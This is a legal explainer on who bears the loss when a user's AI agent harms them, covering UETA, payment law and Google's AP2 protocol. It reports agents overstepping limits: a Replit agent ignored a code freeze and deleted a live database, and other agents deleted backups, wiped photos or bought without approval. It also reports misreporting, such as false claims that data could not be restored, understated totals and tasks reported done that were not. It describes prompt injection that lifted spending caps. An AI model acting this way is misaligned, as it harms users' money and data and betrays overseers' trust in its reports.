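# Legal liability when a user's own AI agent harms them

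## The user, the agent and the companies around it

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions for a person, such as buying, paying, sending or deleting, without the person approving each step. When an agent harms its user, for example by emptying a bank account or wiping a folder, the loss may fall on the user, the company that built the agent, the company that trained the model inside it, the bank or card issuer, or the shop or website where the agent acted. Who bears the loss depends mostly on laws that predate AI agents, namely those on contracts, payments, negligence and defective products.

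### What an agent does and who stands around it

A chatbot produces text and the reader decides what to do with it, while an agent can also act on the user's behalf. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) compares the chatbot to a copilot and the agent to an autopilot. The user sets a goal, and the agent plans the steps and carries them out with outside tools such as a search engine or a spreadsheet. Operator, which OpenAI released in January 2025 as its first agent, typed, clicked and scrolled in a web browser much as a person would.

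Engineers call the program around the model the harness, and it runs in a loop. It sends the model the user's instruction and whatever the agent has read so far. The model returns a next action, such as clicking a button, and the harness performs it and sends back the result. The loop continues until the model's output marks the task as finished or the harness stops to ask the user something.

The user delegates the task, the harness developer builds the agent product, and the model provider trains and supplies the model. The harness developer's work covers the agent's tools, permissions, memory and standing instructions, and the points at which it stops for approval. It helps to distinguish the two companies' roles because they control different safeguards. According to *The Next Wave Arrives* (Quick, Colter and colleagues, 2025), a survey of AI agents in finance, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent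 asks the user to approve purchases, and OpenAI trained the system to refuse bank transfers. A harness developer can add or remove an approval step without changing the model, but a developer that only rents the model can do little about a refusal trained into it.

The other parties include the bank or card issuer, which moves the user's money on orders that appear to come from the user, and the third-party site, meaning the shop, app or online service where the agent acts. Sometimes an attacker also wants the agent to do something other than what the user asked.

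One company often holds several of these roles. OpenAI supplied both the model and the harness for Operator. Amazon's "Buy For Me" feature, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* describes it, lets a shopper buy another merchant's goods on Amazon's site while an agent passes the shopper's payment and address details to that merchant, so Amazon runs both the agent and the shopfront. In other cases, separate firms hold the roles. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post on X by the user lifeof_jer, describes how the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted a company's live database and its volume-level backups in nine seconds with a single request to Railway, the firm that hosted them. The post blames two of the three companies involved.

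A user who sets up an open-source agent does much of what a harness developer does elsewhere, and may find no company to claim against for that part. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six agents on OpenClaw, a free framework that people install themselves. They chose Claude as the model for two agents and Kimi K2.5, which has downloadable weights, for the other four. The user who sets up such an agent also writes its instruction files and grants its permissions. On a personal computer, the agent can by default reach every local file, password and service.

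### How agents fail

Who pays for the harm often depends on which of four kinds of failure caused it: the user gave a vague or wrong instruction, the agent made an error, the agent went beyond its instructions, or someone hijacked the agent.

An agent given a vague instruction can do something the words allow but the user never wanted. Kolt gives the example of a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform from a $100,000 investment. The instruction doesn't rule out any platform or specify how often the agent should check back. A human assistant would fill such gaps from custom and common sense. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) treats this as a problem of under-specification, which is familiar to both lawyers and computer scientists. Instructions can also be wrong, as when a user types the wrong date and the agent books a ticket for that date.

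In an agent error, the user gives a sound instruction and the software carries it out wrongly. On February 7, 2026, by his own account, the venture capitalist Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that works on a user's files, to organize his wife's desktop. He also asked it to delete temporary Office files, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441*. Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC* reports that the agent's script ran a command that erases a folder and everything in it. The agent wrote afterwards that it should have targeted a separate, empty folder, but it erased the one with 15 years of family photographs. The photographs were not in the computer's trash, and Davidov recovered them only because Apple's support staff pointed him to an iCloud feature that restores an earlier backup. In a lawsuit, it would matter that Davidov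 gave the instruction but the photographs were his wife's.

OpenAI's Operator agent clearly exceeded its instructions when it bought eggs for Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist whose account also ran in the NZ Herald. In early 2025, he asked it to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. He gave it his logins for grocery services, without thinking about the credit cards saved there. A few minutes later, his phone showed a purchase on Instacart. Operator had bought eggs for $13.19, more than double the price on another site. Tips and fees brought the total to $31.43, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028*, though Operator reported $19.68. OpenAI had designed Operator to ask for confirmation before any purchase, and it told Fowler that the agent had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. Few disputes will involve both a plain request and a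 developer that admits the failure.

In a larger case in July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was testing Replit's coding agent and had declared a freeze on all changes. Fortune (2025), citing his posts, reported that the agent ran commands anyway and deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent then sent Lemkin messages saying that he could not restore the data, but he restored it by hand. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced automatic separation of test and live databases, better recovery tools and a planning-only mode. Replit could make all of these changes in its own product, which could support an argument that a safer design was available from the start.

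An outsider can hijack the agent. The model receives the user's instructions and the text of web pages and emails through the same channel, so an attacker can plant orders in that text. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) lists it as a risk separate from the model's own mistakes. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) reports that nine of the ten leading models tested by researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale bypassed policies that users had set and lifted the spending caps. Outsiders can also misdirect an agent without planted text. In the laboratory study by Shapira and colleagues, where twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break the agents, some agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, and impostors could pass as the agent's owner.

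These kinds overlap. Davidov's agent made an error about a folder and also deleted something nobody had asked it to delete. The user's lawyer will say that the agent exceeded its instructions, while the developer's lawyer will say that "organize" was vague.

### Agents inside bank accounts

In October, Mills (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported in *Scoop*, an article on the news site Axios, that major American banks had detected third-party agents operating inside customers' accounts. Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo were among the banks racing to contain the risk. Mills told CBS News, in *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, that often the customer had simply given the agent a username and password. This breaks the rules of most banks, which require people to log in themselves.

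In a smaller and more troubling group of cases, some banks tracked agents that telephoned call centers or appeared to act without any user instruction. The evidence is thin. Mills's sources did not give the number of cases or the amount lost, and a Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not observed rogue agents on its platforms. Some of the agents that appeared to act alone may also have been following instructions, since a bank sees the activity in the account but not what the customer told the agent. The sources said many banks cannot tell whether an agent's activity follows the user's wishes. Several have responded by blocking or restricting outside agents and rewriting their terms of service.

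Mills calls an agent "unauthorized" if the bank has not approved it, even if the customer gave it access. In payment law, however, an unauthorized transaction is a payment made without the account holder's authority, and a customer who handed over the password may have given that authority.

### Why nobody can sue the agent

A lawsuit needs a defendant that can owe a duty and pay a judgment. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of United States common law that courts often follow, reserves the roles of principal (the person who delegates) and agent for persons, meaning humans, organizations and other entities that can hold rights and incur obligations. Powell's *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* explains that the *Restatement* classes computer programs with animals and inanimate objects, as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". So an AI agent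 is not an agent in the legal sense. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit adds that an AI agent cannot pay damages or appear in court. In English law too, only humans and bodies with legal personality, such as companies, can act as agents, according to the law firm Thomson Snell & Passmore.

The *Restatement*'s view of programs applies only to the present, and Powell, who thinks its drafters had simpler automated programs in mind, argues that courts should recognize autonomous systems as persons. State legislatures have been rejecting that idea. Idaho passed a law against AI personhood in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026). Utah's statute, *Legal personhood restricted* (Utah Code, 2024), forbids any governmental entity to grant or recognize legal personhood in artificial intelligence, bodies of water,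 plants or the weather. In March 2026 Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2. Its sponsor wanted to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI".

For now, a user harmed by an AI agent has to bring any claim against a human or a company. The Regulatory Review's essay calls laws denying AI legal personhood premature, because none of them provides for a review as the science changes. That objection matters little to a user with a loss today, since the common law already rules out suing the agent, and an agent with no money couldn't pay damages anyway. Some scholars have proposed legal forms for agents that would come with assets or insurance.

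### Kinds of harm and sources of liability

An agent can harm its user in four ways. It can spend or lose the user's money. It can delete or leak their data. Lemkin lost his for a while, and some agents in the study by Shapira and colleagues disclosed sensitive information. It can injure the user's health if it orders medicine or controls equipment, and Fowler wondered what a mistake would mean if an agent had access to his thermostat or car. It can also get the user into legal trouble with other people, for example by defaming someone or breaking a website's rules in the user's name. The bank customers in Mills's report were already in breach of their banks' rules.

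The type of harm affects which claims will succeed. American courts compensate bodily injury and property damage far more readily than purely financial loss, and deleted files are hard to classify as property damage or financial loss.

Liability can come from contract, tort or statute. Contract law enforces promises between particular parties. The user normally has a contract with the harness developer, the bank and the shop, and what each of them owes depends largely on the terms. A user of an agent like Cursor may have no contract with the company whose model runs inside it. Tort duties do not depend on a promise, so a company that carelessly causes harm or sells a defective product can owe compensation to someone it never dealt with. Some statutes assign a loss directly, whatever the parties agreed and often regardless of fault. United States rules, for example, make the bank or card issuer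 bear most of the loss from an unauthorized transaction, and they are frequently a consumer's quickest way to recover the money.

Frankfurt Kurnit also expects agency law, the rules on when one person's acts bind another, to be among the most important frameworks for AI agents. The *Restatement*, however, does not treat programs as agents. The rules are still useful by analogy, since a court has to decide whether the software's act counts as the user's.

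### Ana's three cases

Ana, a consumer, gives an AI agent her credit card, her bank login and access to her cloud storage. Each of the following cases is independent of the others.

- Case 1: Ana tells the agent to book a changeable return flight for under $400. The agent buys a non-refundable one for $1,450.
- Case 2: Hidden text on a web page makes the agent send $3,000 from Ana's bank account to a stranger.
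- Case 3: Ana tells the agent to tidy her storage. The agent deletes her family photographs, and recovery costs $600.

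## Instructions, limits and records that decide a dispute

Most disputes over an agent's act depend on what the user permitted and what the agent did. *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a June 2026 note from the law firm Goodwin, describes the law between a user and a bank as largely settled, because a user who hands over credentials is generally liable for what follows. Between a user and the company running the agent, the note says the outcome depends on "what the user said, what the agent understood, and what records exist". The user creates much of that evidence before the agent starts work, often without realizing it.

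### Choices made before delegating

A spending cap works best when the agent cannot change it. In Case 1, Ana asked for a flight under $400. Her message is good evidence that she never permitted a $1,450 purchase, but it could not stop the payment. A $400 limit set with the card issuer would have blocked it. Caps that the agent's own software enforces are weaker. The Cornell Tech and Yale researchers got most of the leading models to lift them. A generous cap can also hurt the user. If Ana had set a $2,000 limit and typed only "book me a flight to Lisbon", the developer would cite the limit as evidence that $1,450 was acceptable.

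A list of permitted shops settles whether the agent bought from somewhere it shouldn't have, but it doesn't help when the agent makes the wrong purchase from a permitted shop. For example, a list of the grocery services Fowler used would probably not have prevented Operator's egg purchase.

An approval step before purchase produces the strongest evidence, which can help either side. OpenAI had designed Operator to ask before buying, so the missing approval suggested a fault in its product. A user who approves the wrong thing has a weaker case. *Agent Factory Recap* (Meir Lador, 2025) reports a Google product manager's view that a shopper who wanted teal shoes but approved a cart showing blue ones is responsible. That view is persuasive only if the shopper saw the real cart. Operator understated the total of Fowler's order, and a user who approves an agent's summary may have approved something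 other than what the shop charged for. Goodwin therefore advises providers to record what the consumer reviewed, when, and under what conditions, and considers a checkbox or voice prompt insufficient.

ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in November 2026, asks the user to approve every purchase. Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, doubts that this will last. In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) calls an agent that always asks only "a faster checkout button". If users start approving an instruction instead of each purchase, the wording of that instruction will matter far more.

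The means of payment affects whether anyone can tell the agent's acts from the user's. A virtual card is a card number issued for limited use, often with its own cap. If Ana gives such a card only to the agent, every charge on it came through the agent or through someone who stole the number from it. A shared bank login doesn't separate their activity in this way. In American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, Chris Ward, head of enterprise payments at the bank Truist, says he built working agents in about ten minutes and doubts that his own bank's systems would distinguish their activity from his. In Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, a security executive advises giving agents read-only access where possible, and a dedicated account with a small balance where they must pay.

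Keeping an agent's money in a separate account limits the loss but does not determine who bears it. Robinhood, the trading app, does this and also provides hard spending limits and a one-tap off switch, but its terms still make the customer assume "all risk for orders placed by your AI agent".

The user needs a way to withdraw the agent's permission and a record of when they did so. Websites commonly let an agent in with an access token, a piece of data that a service accepts as proof of permission, so that the user need not share a password. A token issued weeks ago may still allow purchases even if the user has told the agent today only to look. Revoking the token in the site's settings establishes the time after which the agent no longer had permission to be there. Telling the bank that permission has been withdrawn is a separate step with its own legal effect on later transfers.

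### After a loss

The user first needs to stop the agent by revoking its tokens, changing passwords and freezing the card, because typing "stop" may not work. According to a repost on longform.social, Yue, a researcher at Meta, asked an agent to suggest which emails to delete and added "Don't take action until I tell you to". It deleted emails anyway and continued while she begged it to stop. By her account, her large inbox had triggered compaction, in which the harness shortens a long conversation so that the model can handle it, and this removed her instruction. The story comes from Yue's own posts, but it illustrates how a limit can be in the saved conversation yet missing from the text the model received when it acted.

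The user should then save the evidence before closing any account, since closing it may erase the history. Four things matter most:

- the full conversation, including earlier sessions, standing instructions and settings;
- the action log, which lists each click, command or request with its time and result;
- every approval, with the screen the user saw;
- receipts, order confirmations, bank alerts and the shop's terms on that day.

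The agent's own explanation is poor evidence of what happened. Shapira and colleagues found several cases in which agents reported a task as complete when the system's state showed otherwise. Replit's agent wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore his data. The Cursor agent's written "confession" is also poor evidence, because a model produces such text after the event and may get it wrong. It is worth keeping and may embarrass a developer, but a log that the software wrote as each step ran is much harder to dispute.

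The user can write down which of the four failures the records support. The instruction was vague or wrong if its words cover what the agent did. The agent made an error if it tried to do what was permitted but did it wrong, as with Davidov's photographs. It exceeded its instructions if it crossed a limit that the user had set. Signs of hijacking are a page or email that the agent read just before it changed course, and a payment or message to a stranger. In Ana's Case 2, the hidden text is the crucial evidence, and she should save the page at once because the attacker can remove it.

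A dated note written on the day of the harm is more convincing than a theory formed after the bank has refused a refund. Yue would need one entry recording that the agent exceeded its instructions, which she can show, and another on whether the harness developer's compaction step caused it, which the log might show.

### Who holds the records

No single company has all the records needed to explain a disputed purchase. In Stuff's *An AI agent spent your money* (2026), Aashis Luitel, who teaches artificial intelligence at the University of the Cumberlands, gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one. The retailer has an order from the user's account, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. Each record may be accurate, but none connects the charge to the task.

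The harness developer usually holds the conversation, the approvals and the action log, and the user can often copy or export at least the conversation. The model provider may hold the text that the harness sent to the model, but a user without an account there has no obvious way to get it. The shop has records of the cart and the order, and the bank has records of the payment and the login or device used to make it. Users who install an open-source agent such as OpenClaw hold most of its records on their own machines. They can get these records easily, but an opponent may suggest that they edited them.

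If a company offers no way to download the records, the user can request them in writing and ask the company to preserve its logs. Data protection law in the European Union and the United Kingdom lets people obtain the personal data a company holds about them, normally within a month, and California gives consumers a similar right against larger businesses. In an American lawsuit the parties can compel each other to produce documents, and a new EU directive on defective products lets courts order disclosure. All of these routes can take longer than some companies keep their logs.

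The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in the US Senate in July 2026, would help a little. It would generally require "custodial user agents", which act for a user with documented and revocable authority, to keep real-time records of what they do. It would also have the National Institute of Standards and Technology find or develop ways to verify that a user delegated authority. But Luitel points out in Stuff that the bill does not expressly require records that link the agent's provider, the shop and the payment service.

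### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025 to create those links for purchases. It centers on the mandate, a digitally signed statement of what the user authorized. The signature lets anyone check who signed the statement and whether it has been changed since. A checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant, while a payment mandate covers the money and goes to the companies that handle the payment. Either can be open, setting conditions for a future purchase, or closed, covering one particular cart.

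AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* gives the remaining parts to a credential provider, such as a digital wallet, the merchant's payment processor, and a "trusted surface". The trusted surface is a screen where the user gives consent, and it must run on ordinary code, with no language model behind it. AP2's *Flow Examples* set out a purchase in the user's absence, which for Ana's flight would run as follows:

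1. Ana describes the flight. The agent turns her request into conditions, and the trusted surface shows them to her.
2. Ana approves, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate. Both contain the agent's cryptographic key, so that another program cannot use them.
3. The agent shops while Ana is away. The merchant sends it a signed checkout with the items and the price.
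4. The agent writes closed mandates for that checkout and signs them with its own key. Each contains a hash, a short code computed from the checkout, which would no longer match if someone altered the cart.
5. The credential provider, sometimes with the card network, tests the payment against Ana's conditions and issues a payment token if it fits.
6. The merchant tests the cart against her conditions for the goods and starts the payment. Its processor confirms that the payment belongs to that cart.
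7. The merchant and the processor return signed receipts.

If Ana stays present, she sees the final cart and approves the closed mandates herself. If she is absent and the merchant is unsure what she wants, the merchant can call her back to decide.

The merchant sees the goods and the conditions that apply to them. The payment companies see the payee, the amount, the card or account, and the hash, but no list of goods. Neither receives Ana's conversation with the agent. This protects her privacy, but the conversation stays with the agent's provider, where it may be hard to obtain.

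In Case 1, AP2 would have blocked the overpriced ticket but might not have enforced Ana's wish for a changeable one. Its *Payment Mandate* defines eight kinds of limit, including an amount range, a list of payees and a time window, so a $400 maximum would block a $1,450 ticket at step 5. The *Checkout Mandate* defines only two limits on the purchase itself, the permitted merchants and the acceptable items. It has no specific field for whether a ticket is changeable, although developers can add new kinds of limit. Unless the agent had listed only changeable tickets as acceptable, a non-refundable one for $390 would pass every check.

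AP2 does not help in Case 3, where there was no purchase, or in Case 2 if the agent used Ana's bank login to send the transfer. It also does not help when an agent clicks through a shop's ordinary checkout page.

Where mandates exist, they can settle a good deal. The first version of AP2 matched types of dispute to evidence. If the agent picked the wrong item and the user approved the cart, the signed cart shows that the user accepted the mistake. If the agent bought something outside the user's signed conditions, comparing those conditions with the cart reveals the difference. For an account takeover, investigators would look at how the supposed user logged in and signed.

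The proof has two weaknesses. The agent drafts the conditions, so a user who approves them too quickly may sign the agent's misreading of their instructions, and only the original conversation would reveal the mistake. One permitted arrangement also lets the agent provider sign with its own key instead of the user's. The signature then proves only that the provider vouched for the user's consent, which is weak evidence when the provider is the opposing party.

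Users may also have difficulty obtaining the mandates. The specification lists the shopping agent and the merchant as possible sources of the checkout mandate in a dispute, and the shopping agent and the payment companies as possible sources of the payment mandate, but it doesn't list the user for either. Massar criticized the first version for this in *Agentic Protocol Fragility*, because a consumer who changes phones or switches to another agent has no way to retrieve the original mandate. Version 0.2 notes that automatic retrieval would be useful but leaves both retrieval and retention periods outside its scope.

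### Proof of a purchase and responsibility for it

Critics mainly object that AP2 can document an unwanted purchase perfectly without determining who pays for it. Luitel makes this point about the shirt, and Wagman about a family holiday with a $5,000 budget, for which the agent books non-refundable flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. The user authorized every payment, and every merchant delivered what the agent ordered. Wagman argues that a signature cannot prove that the agent understood the user, acted in the user's interest or was free of outside incentives. Wagman also argues that no current rule determines whether the user, the model provider, the merchant, the platform or the payment company must cover the loss.

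According to AP2's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Google's protocol is meant to supply evidence that helps payment networks establish who is accountable, not to decide that itself. The first version noted that each network would write its own liability rules. That is reasonable for a technical standard, but it only partly helps a harmed user, because network rules mostly divide losses among banks and merchants. Visa also requires agent providers to register, verify instructions and keep records, but as Goodwin observes, even if a provider complies with such rules, a customer can still sue it for exceeding the authority it was given.

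The industry is also unlikely to fill the gap by itself. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, began work on agent payments in April 2026, starting from AP2 and a Mastercard proposal (FIDO Alliance, 2026). Wagman expects private standards of this sort to handle identity well and liability badly, since each company involved would rather another bore the loss. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that a New York enforcement attorney argued at a banking conference in November that AI providers should bear losses when their software exceeds its instructions. The attorney's opinion does not bind courts.

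### When the instruction is silent

Better records help resolve the easy cases, but in the hard ones everyone already agrees on what happened. Goodwin's example is an agent that books a connecting flight matching everything the user specified, but with only one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The user probably can't use the ticket.

The user would argue that a ticket has to be usable and that nobody should have to include that in their instructions. The developer would reply that the user chose the terms and the agent met them. If the airline sold both legs on one ticket, that would help the developer, because it suggests the airline thought the connection was possible. Mandates add little here, because the cart matches the conditions. Even the user's approval may not settle the dispute if the screen showed the price and departure time but not the customs stop.

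No user can list every contingency, so an agent has to fill gaps in its instructions. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) warns that an agent could easily overstep its authority in doing so and leave the user with unintended obligations. Goodwin says developers can either treat a purchase as authorized once the most important conditions are met or make the user review the terms each time. Reviewing the terms prevents more disputes but makes the product less attractive. Goodwin also suggests a less burdensome step, stating in advance how much discretion the agent has over things the user didn't mention. Wagman would let users set their own rules for when the agent must ask, such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me".

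Without such a clause, the surrounding evidence matters. The log may show that the agent had the connection time and the airport available. The user may have mentioned two suitcases in an earlier message. A court may expect more of an agent that its developer advertised as an expert travel planner than of a tool that fills in forms. Ana's Case 1 is much simpler because she stated both the price and the need for a changeable ticket.

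### Sorting a claim

The law that governs a claim depends on the payment method, the kind of failure, the kind of harm and the type of account. The payment method comes first because it determines which statute applies, and some deadlines are short. A single loss usually supports several claims, which can proceed at the same time. Ana's Case 2 involves a hijacking, a bank transfer, a loss of money and a consumer account, so she would start with her bank and then consider claims against the developer and the attacker. The statutes in the table are U.S. law.

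| What to establish | Answer | Branch of law |
|---|---|---|
| Payment method | Credit card | Truth in Lending Act and Regulation Z; chargeback rules of the card network |
| | Debit card or electronic transfer from a consumer account | Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E |
| | Wire transfer | Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, as state law |
| | No payment | Contract, negligence and product liability |
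| Kind of failure | Vague or wrong instruction | Contract law on whether the purchase binds the user; the developer's terms |
| | Agent error | Rules on mistakes in electronic contracts; contract, negligence and product liability claims against the developer |
| | Agent exceeded its instructions | Attribution and, by analogy, agency law; contract claims against the developer |
| | Hijacking | Payment law on unauthorized transactions; claims against the attacker, the site and the developer |
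| Kind of harm | Money | Payment law first; the economic loss rule may bar negligence claims |
| | Lost or leaked data | Contract and negligence; privacy law for leaks; product liability in the EU |
| | Bodily injury | Negligence and product liability |
| | Legal trouble with others | Law on the user's responsibility for the agent's acts; contract claims against the developer |
| Type of account | Consumer | The consumer payment statutes above; consumer protection law |
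| | Business | Article 4A for transfers, with the bank's security procedure often decisive; otherwise mainly contract |

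## Whether a contract made by the agent binds the user

An order the user never wanted can still be a valid contract with the shop. American statutes generally treat an agent's order as the user's own, even if no person reviewed it, so the user needs a legal ground to undo it, and few are available. A user who has to pay the shop may still recover the money from the company that built the agent, but that is a separate claim with its own rules.

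### The American statutes

The main text is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA), a 1999 model law for state legislatures from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. According to the law firm Proskauer, the District of Columbia and every state except New York have enacted it.

UETA defines an electronic agent as a computer program or similar automated tool that acts or responds "without review or action by an individual". Its official comments describe such an agent as a tool of the person who uses it. An AI agent that shops while its user sleeps easily fits the definition. If the user approves the final cart, the purchase is closer to an ordinary online order.

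Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. This covers most agent purchases, because the shop's checkout is also an electronic agent. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Automated transactions; contracts* repeats the model almost word for word, and other states made only minor changes. The section removes the old objection that a person on each side must intend to agree at the moment the contract is made. According to the drafters, the necessary intention "flows from the programing and use of the machine". Ordinary contract law still determines the terms.

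Section 9 covers attribution, which treats a program's act as the act of a particular person. An electronic record, such as an order, is attributable to a person "if it was the act of the person". The shop can prove this in any way, for example by showing that the order came through the user's password. The drafters count the acts of a person's electronic agent as that person's own, so nobody can attribute an order to a machine. One of their examples is a computer that issues purchase orders when stock falls within set parameters. The user can rebut attribution with evidence of fraud or forgery. Even if the order is the user's, its effect depends on the circumstances and any agreement between the parties.

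Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 (15 U.S.C. 7001(h)), a contract in interstate commerce does not lose its force solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Congress did not define that phrase. TinyFish, a company that makes web agents, notes that the Senate report on an earlier version of the bill left attribution to existing common law. UETA generally takes precedence over E-SIGN in states that have enacted it.

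New York has its own electronic signature statute, which neither provides for electronic agents nor prohibits them. Proskauer expects a New York court to apply E-SIGN's clause or look to UETA for guidance. But UETA's rule on correcting errors is not New York law, so a user there has to rely on the common law of mistake.

### Errors that a customer can undo

UETA's section 10 gives individuals a limited right to escape a mistaken order. Suppose Ana books on an airline's website herself, without any AI agent, and enters two passengers instead of one. She can undo the booking only if all of these conditions hold:

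- The transaction is automated and involves an individual. The airline's website takes bookings with no employee reviewing them, so hers qualifies.
- She made the error herself, and made it "in dealing with the electronic agent of another person". The airline's checkout is such an agent.
- The airline's system gave her no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. The drafters' example of a sufficient safeguard is a screen that repeats what the customer entered and asks for confirmation. Most checkouts have one, so the right rarely helps.
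- Once she learns of the error, she promptly tells the airline about it and says that she did not intend the order to bind her. A complaint that mentions only the error could fall short.
- She takes reasonable steps to return what she received, or to destroy it if the airline asks.
- She has not used it or benefited from it. She can't fly and then ask for the fare back. The drafters considered that even access to information could be a benefit, so a customer who has opened a paid report probably cannot undo that purchase.

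The parties cannot contract out of this right. A clause in the airline's terms making every booking final would not defeat it.

A separate rule in section 10 covers machine errors as well as human ones, but it applies only if the buyer and the seller agreed to use a security procedure for detecting errors. If only one of them followed the procedure, and the other would have caught the error by following it, the one who complied can avoid the order. Google's Agent Payments Protocol might count as such a procedure. If a merchant accepted Ana's signed conditions and then failed to check the cart against them, she might be able to cancel. Under section 10, all other errors are governed by the parties' contract and other law, including the law of mistake.

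### When the user's own agent makes the error

Commentators have read section 10 as going further. Stanford Law School's post on purchasing agents says it lets customers reverse a transaction if their own agent gave them no means of preventing or correcting an error, and concludes that a provider's disclaimers cannot remove this right. The Future of Privacy Forum reads the section the same way, and adds that the right exists "even if the user made the error". If these readings are right, Ana could cancel her $1,450 flight just because her agent never showed her the cart.

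The wording of section 10 supports a narrower reading. It protects an individual against an error "made by the individual", so it covers only the user's own errors. The error must also occur in dealings with someone else's electronic agent. A supporter of the broader reading could reply that Ana's agent belongs to its developer, so she was dealing with another person's electronic agent when she typed her request. But section 10 also requires her to tell "the other person" that she does not intend to be bound by the record that this person received. If the other person is the developer, that record is her request to the agent, and escaping the request does not undo the airline's booking.

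The drafters' comments more explicitly limit the right to human error in dealing with the other party's electronic agent. They call an error made by an electronic agent a "system error", which the agreed security procedure or the law of mistake must resolve. They also explain that the right gives sellers who use machines a reason to add a confirmation screen. An airline can add a screen to its own checkout but not to Ana's agent, so letting her cancel would penalize it for lacking a safeguard it could not have installed.

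Section 10 also applies only to changes and errors in a transmission between the parties, a limit that the broader reading overlooks. The drafters give the example of a buyer who orders 100 widgets and whose computer changes the number to 1,000 on the way to the seller. Ana's airline received exactly the order her agent sent. The discrepancy was between that order and her instruction to the agent, which was never meant for the airline.

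Maine may be an exception. Its version, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, refers to the electronic agent "of a person" instead of "another person". A Maine user who typed the wrong date into her own agent, and had no chance to correct it, could argue that the statute covers her mistake. The statute would still not cover the agent's mistake if she typed the right date and the agent misread it.

According to Stanford's post, these provisions are largely untested, and a sympathetic court could interpret them broadly. Developers therefore have good reason to offer a review step anyway. But a user should not rely on section 10 to cancel an agent's mistake, or to override a term such as Robinhood's, which puts all risk from the agent's orders on the customer. The section also bars agreements that exclude the law of mistake, but this protection is limited because that law itself lets a contract assign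 the risk of a mistake to one side.

### Arguments over strict attribution

Strict attribution treats everything the agent does in a transaction as the user's act, whatever the user told it. Its strongest support is the objective theory of contract, under which a person's words and conduct mean what a reasonable person on the other side would take them to mean. The airline saw an order with Ana's name and a working card. It could not read the conversation containing her $400 limit, so the limit legally resembles an unspoken thought.

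Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin build on this theory in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). An AI program has no intentions to examine, so they argue that the law should judge its conduct by objective standards and hold the people who use it responsible. According to TinyFish's summary of the argument for contracts, someone who deploys an AI agent cannot escape a deal by claiming not to know what the agent did.

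American courts faced a similar problem with the telegraph. In *Ayer v. Western Union* (1887), a Maine lumber dealer wired an offer to sell laths at "two ten" per thousand, and the telegraph company dropped the word "ten". Maine's highest court held the dealer to the lower price because he, not the buyer, had chosen the telegraph, but it let him recover the difference from the company. The reasoning still fits AI agents, although they have far more discretion than a telegraph clerk, because the user chooses the agent and the shop sees only what the agent sends.

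TinyFish describes a 1999 working-group memorandum to the drafters of UETA that proposed treating whatever an electronic agent did as done by its user, but giving the user a defense if the agent malfunctioned, behaved unpredictably, lacked authority or was hijacked. The final Act doesn't list these defenses. It relies on the general law of fraud, forgery and mistake, which is awkward to apply to hijacking. For example, if hidden text on a web page makes an agent order gift cards, the order comes from the user's own account with the right password. Nobody forged anything in the usual sense, but the user can fairly say that the attacker caused the order.

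The drafters foresaw computers that "learn through experience" and act autonomously, and they left it to courts to adapt the definition of electronic agent. Scholz (2018) finds only a "tenuous case" under existing law for enforcing contracts made by "black box" algorithms, whose decisions nobody can understand in advance. Proskauer questions the idea that intention comes from "programming and use", because different people program and use an AI agent. For instance, a developer could program its agent to favor a partner shop, and the resulting purchase would reflect the developer's intention as much as the user's.

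The law of human agents offers a middle course. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026) quotes a definition of an agent as someone with power to affect the principal's legal relations, subject to the principal's right of control. If Ana asked a friend to buy a ticket under $400 and he paid $1,450 in her name, he would lack actual authority. The contract would bind her only if he had apparent authority, meaning that something she said or did led the airline to reasonably believe he was authorized. Kerr's *Spirits in the Material World* (1999) applied this approach to software, so that an electronic agent's contract binds the user if the user gave the agent authority.

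Applying agency law by analogy would help a user who can prove a clear limit, but the airline would lose the sale and have no agent to claim compensation from. A friend who exceeded his authority would normally have to compensate the airline himself, but an AI agent can't. The analogy is most attractive where the merchant could see the limit. Under Google's protocol, the merchant receives the user's conditions for the goods, so it could hardly claim it reasonably believed the agent was authorised to buy something else. The spending cap goes to the payment companies, so the merchant might not know about it.

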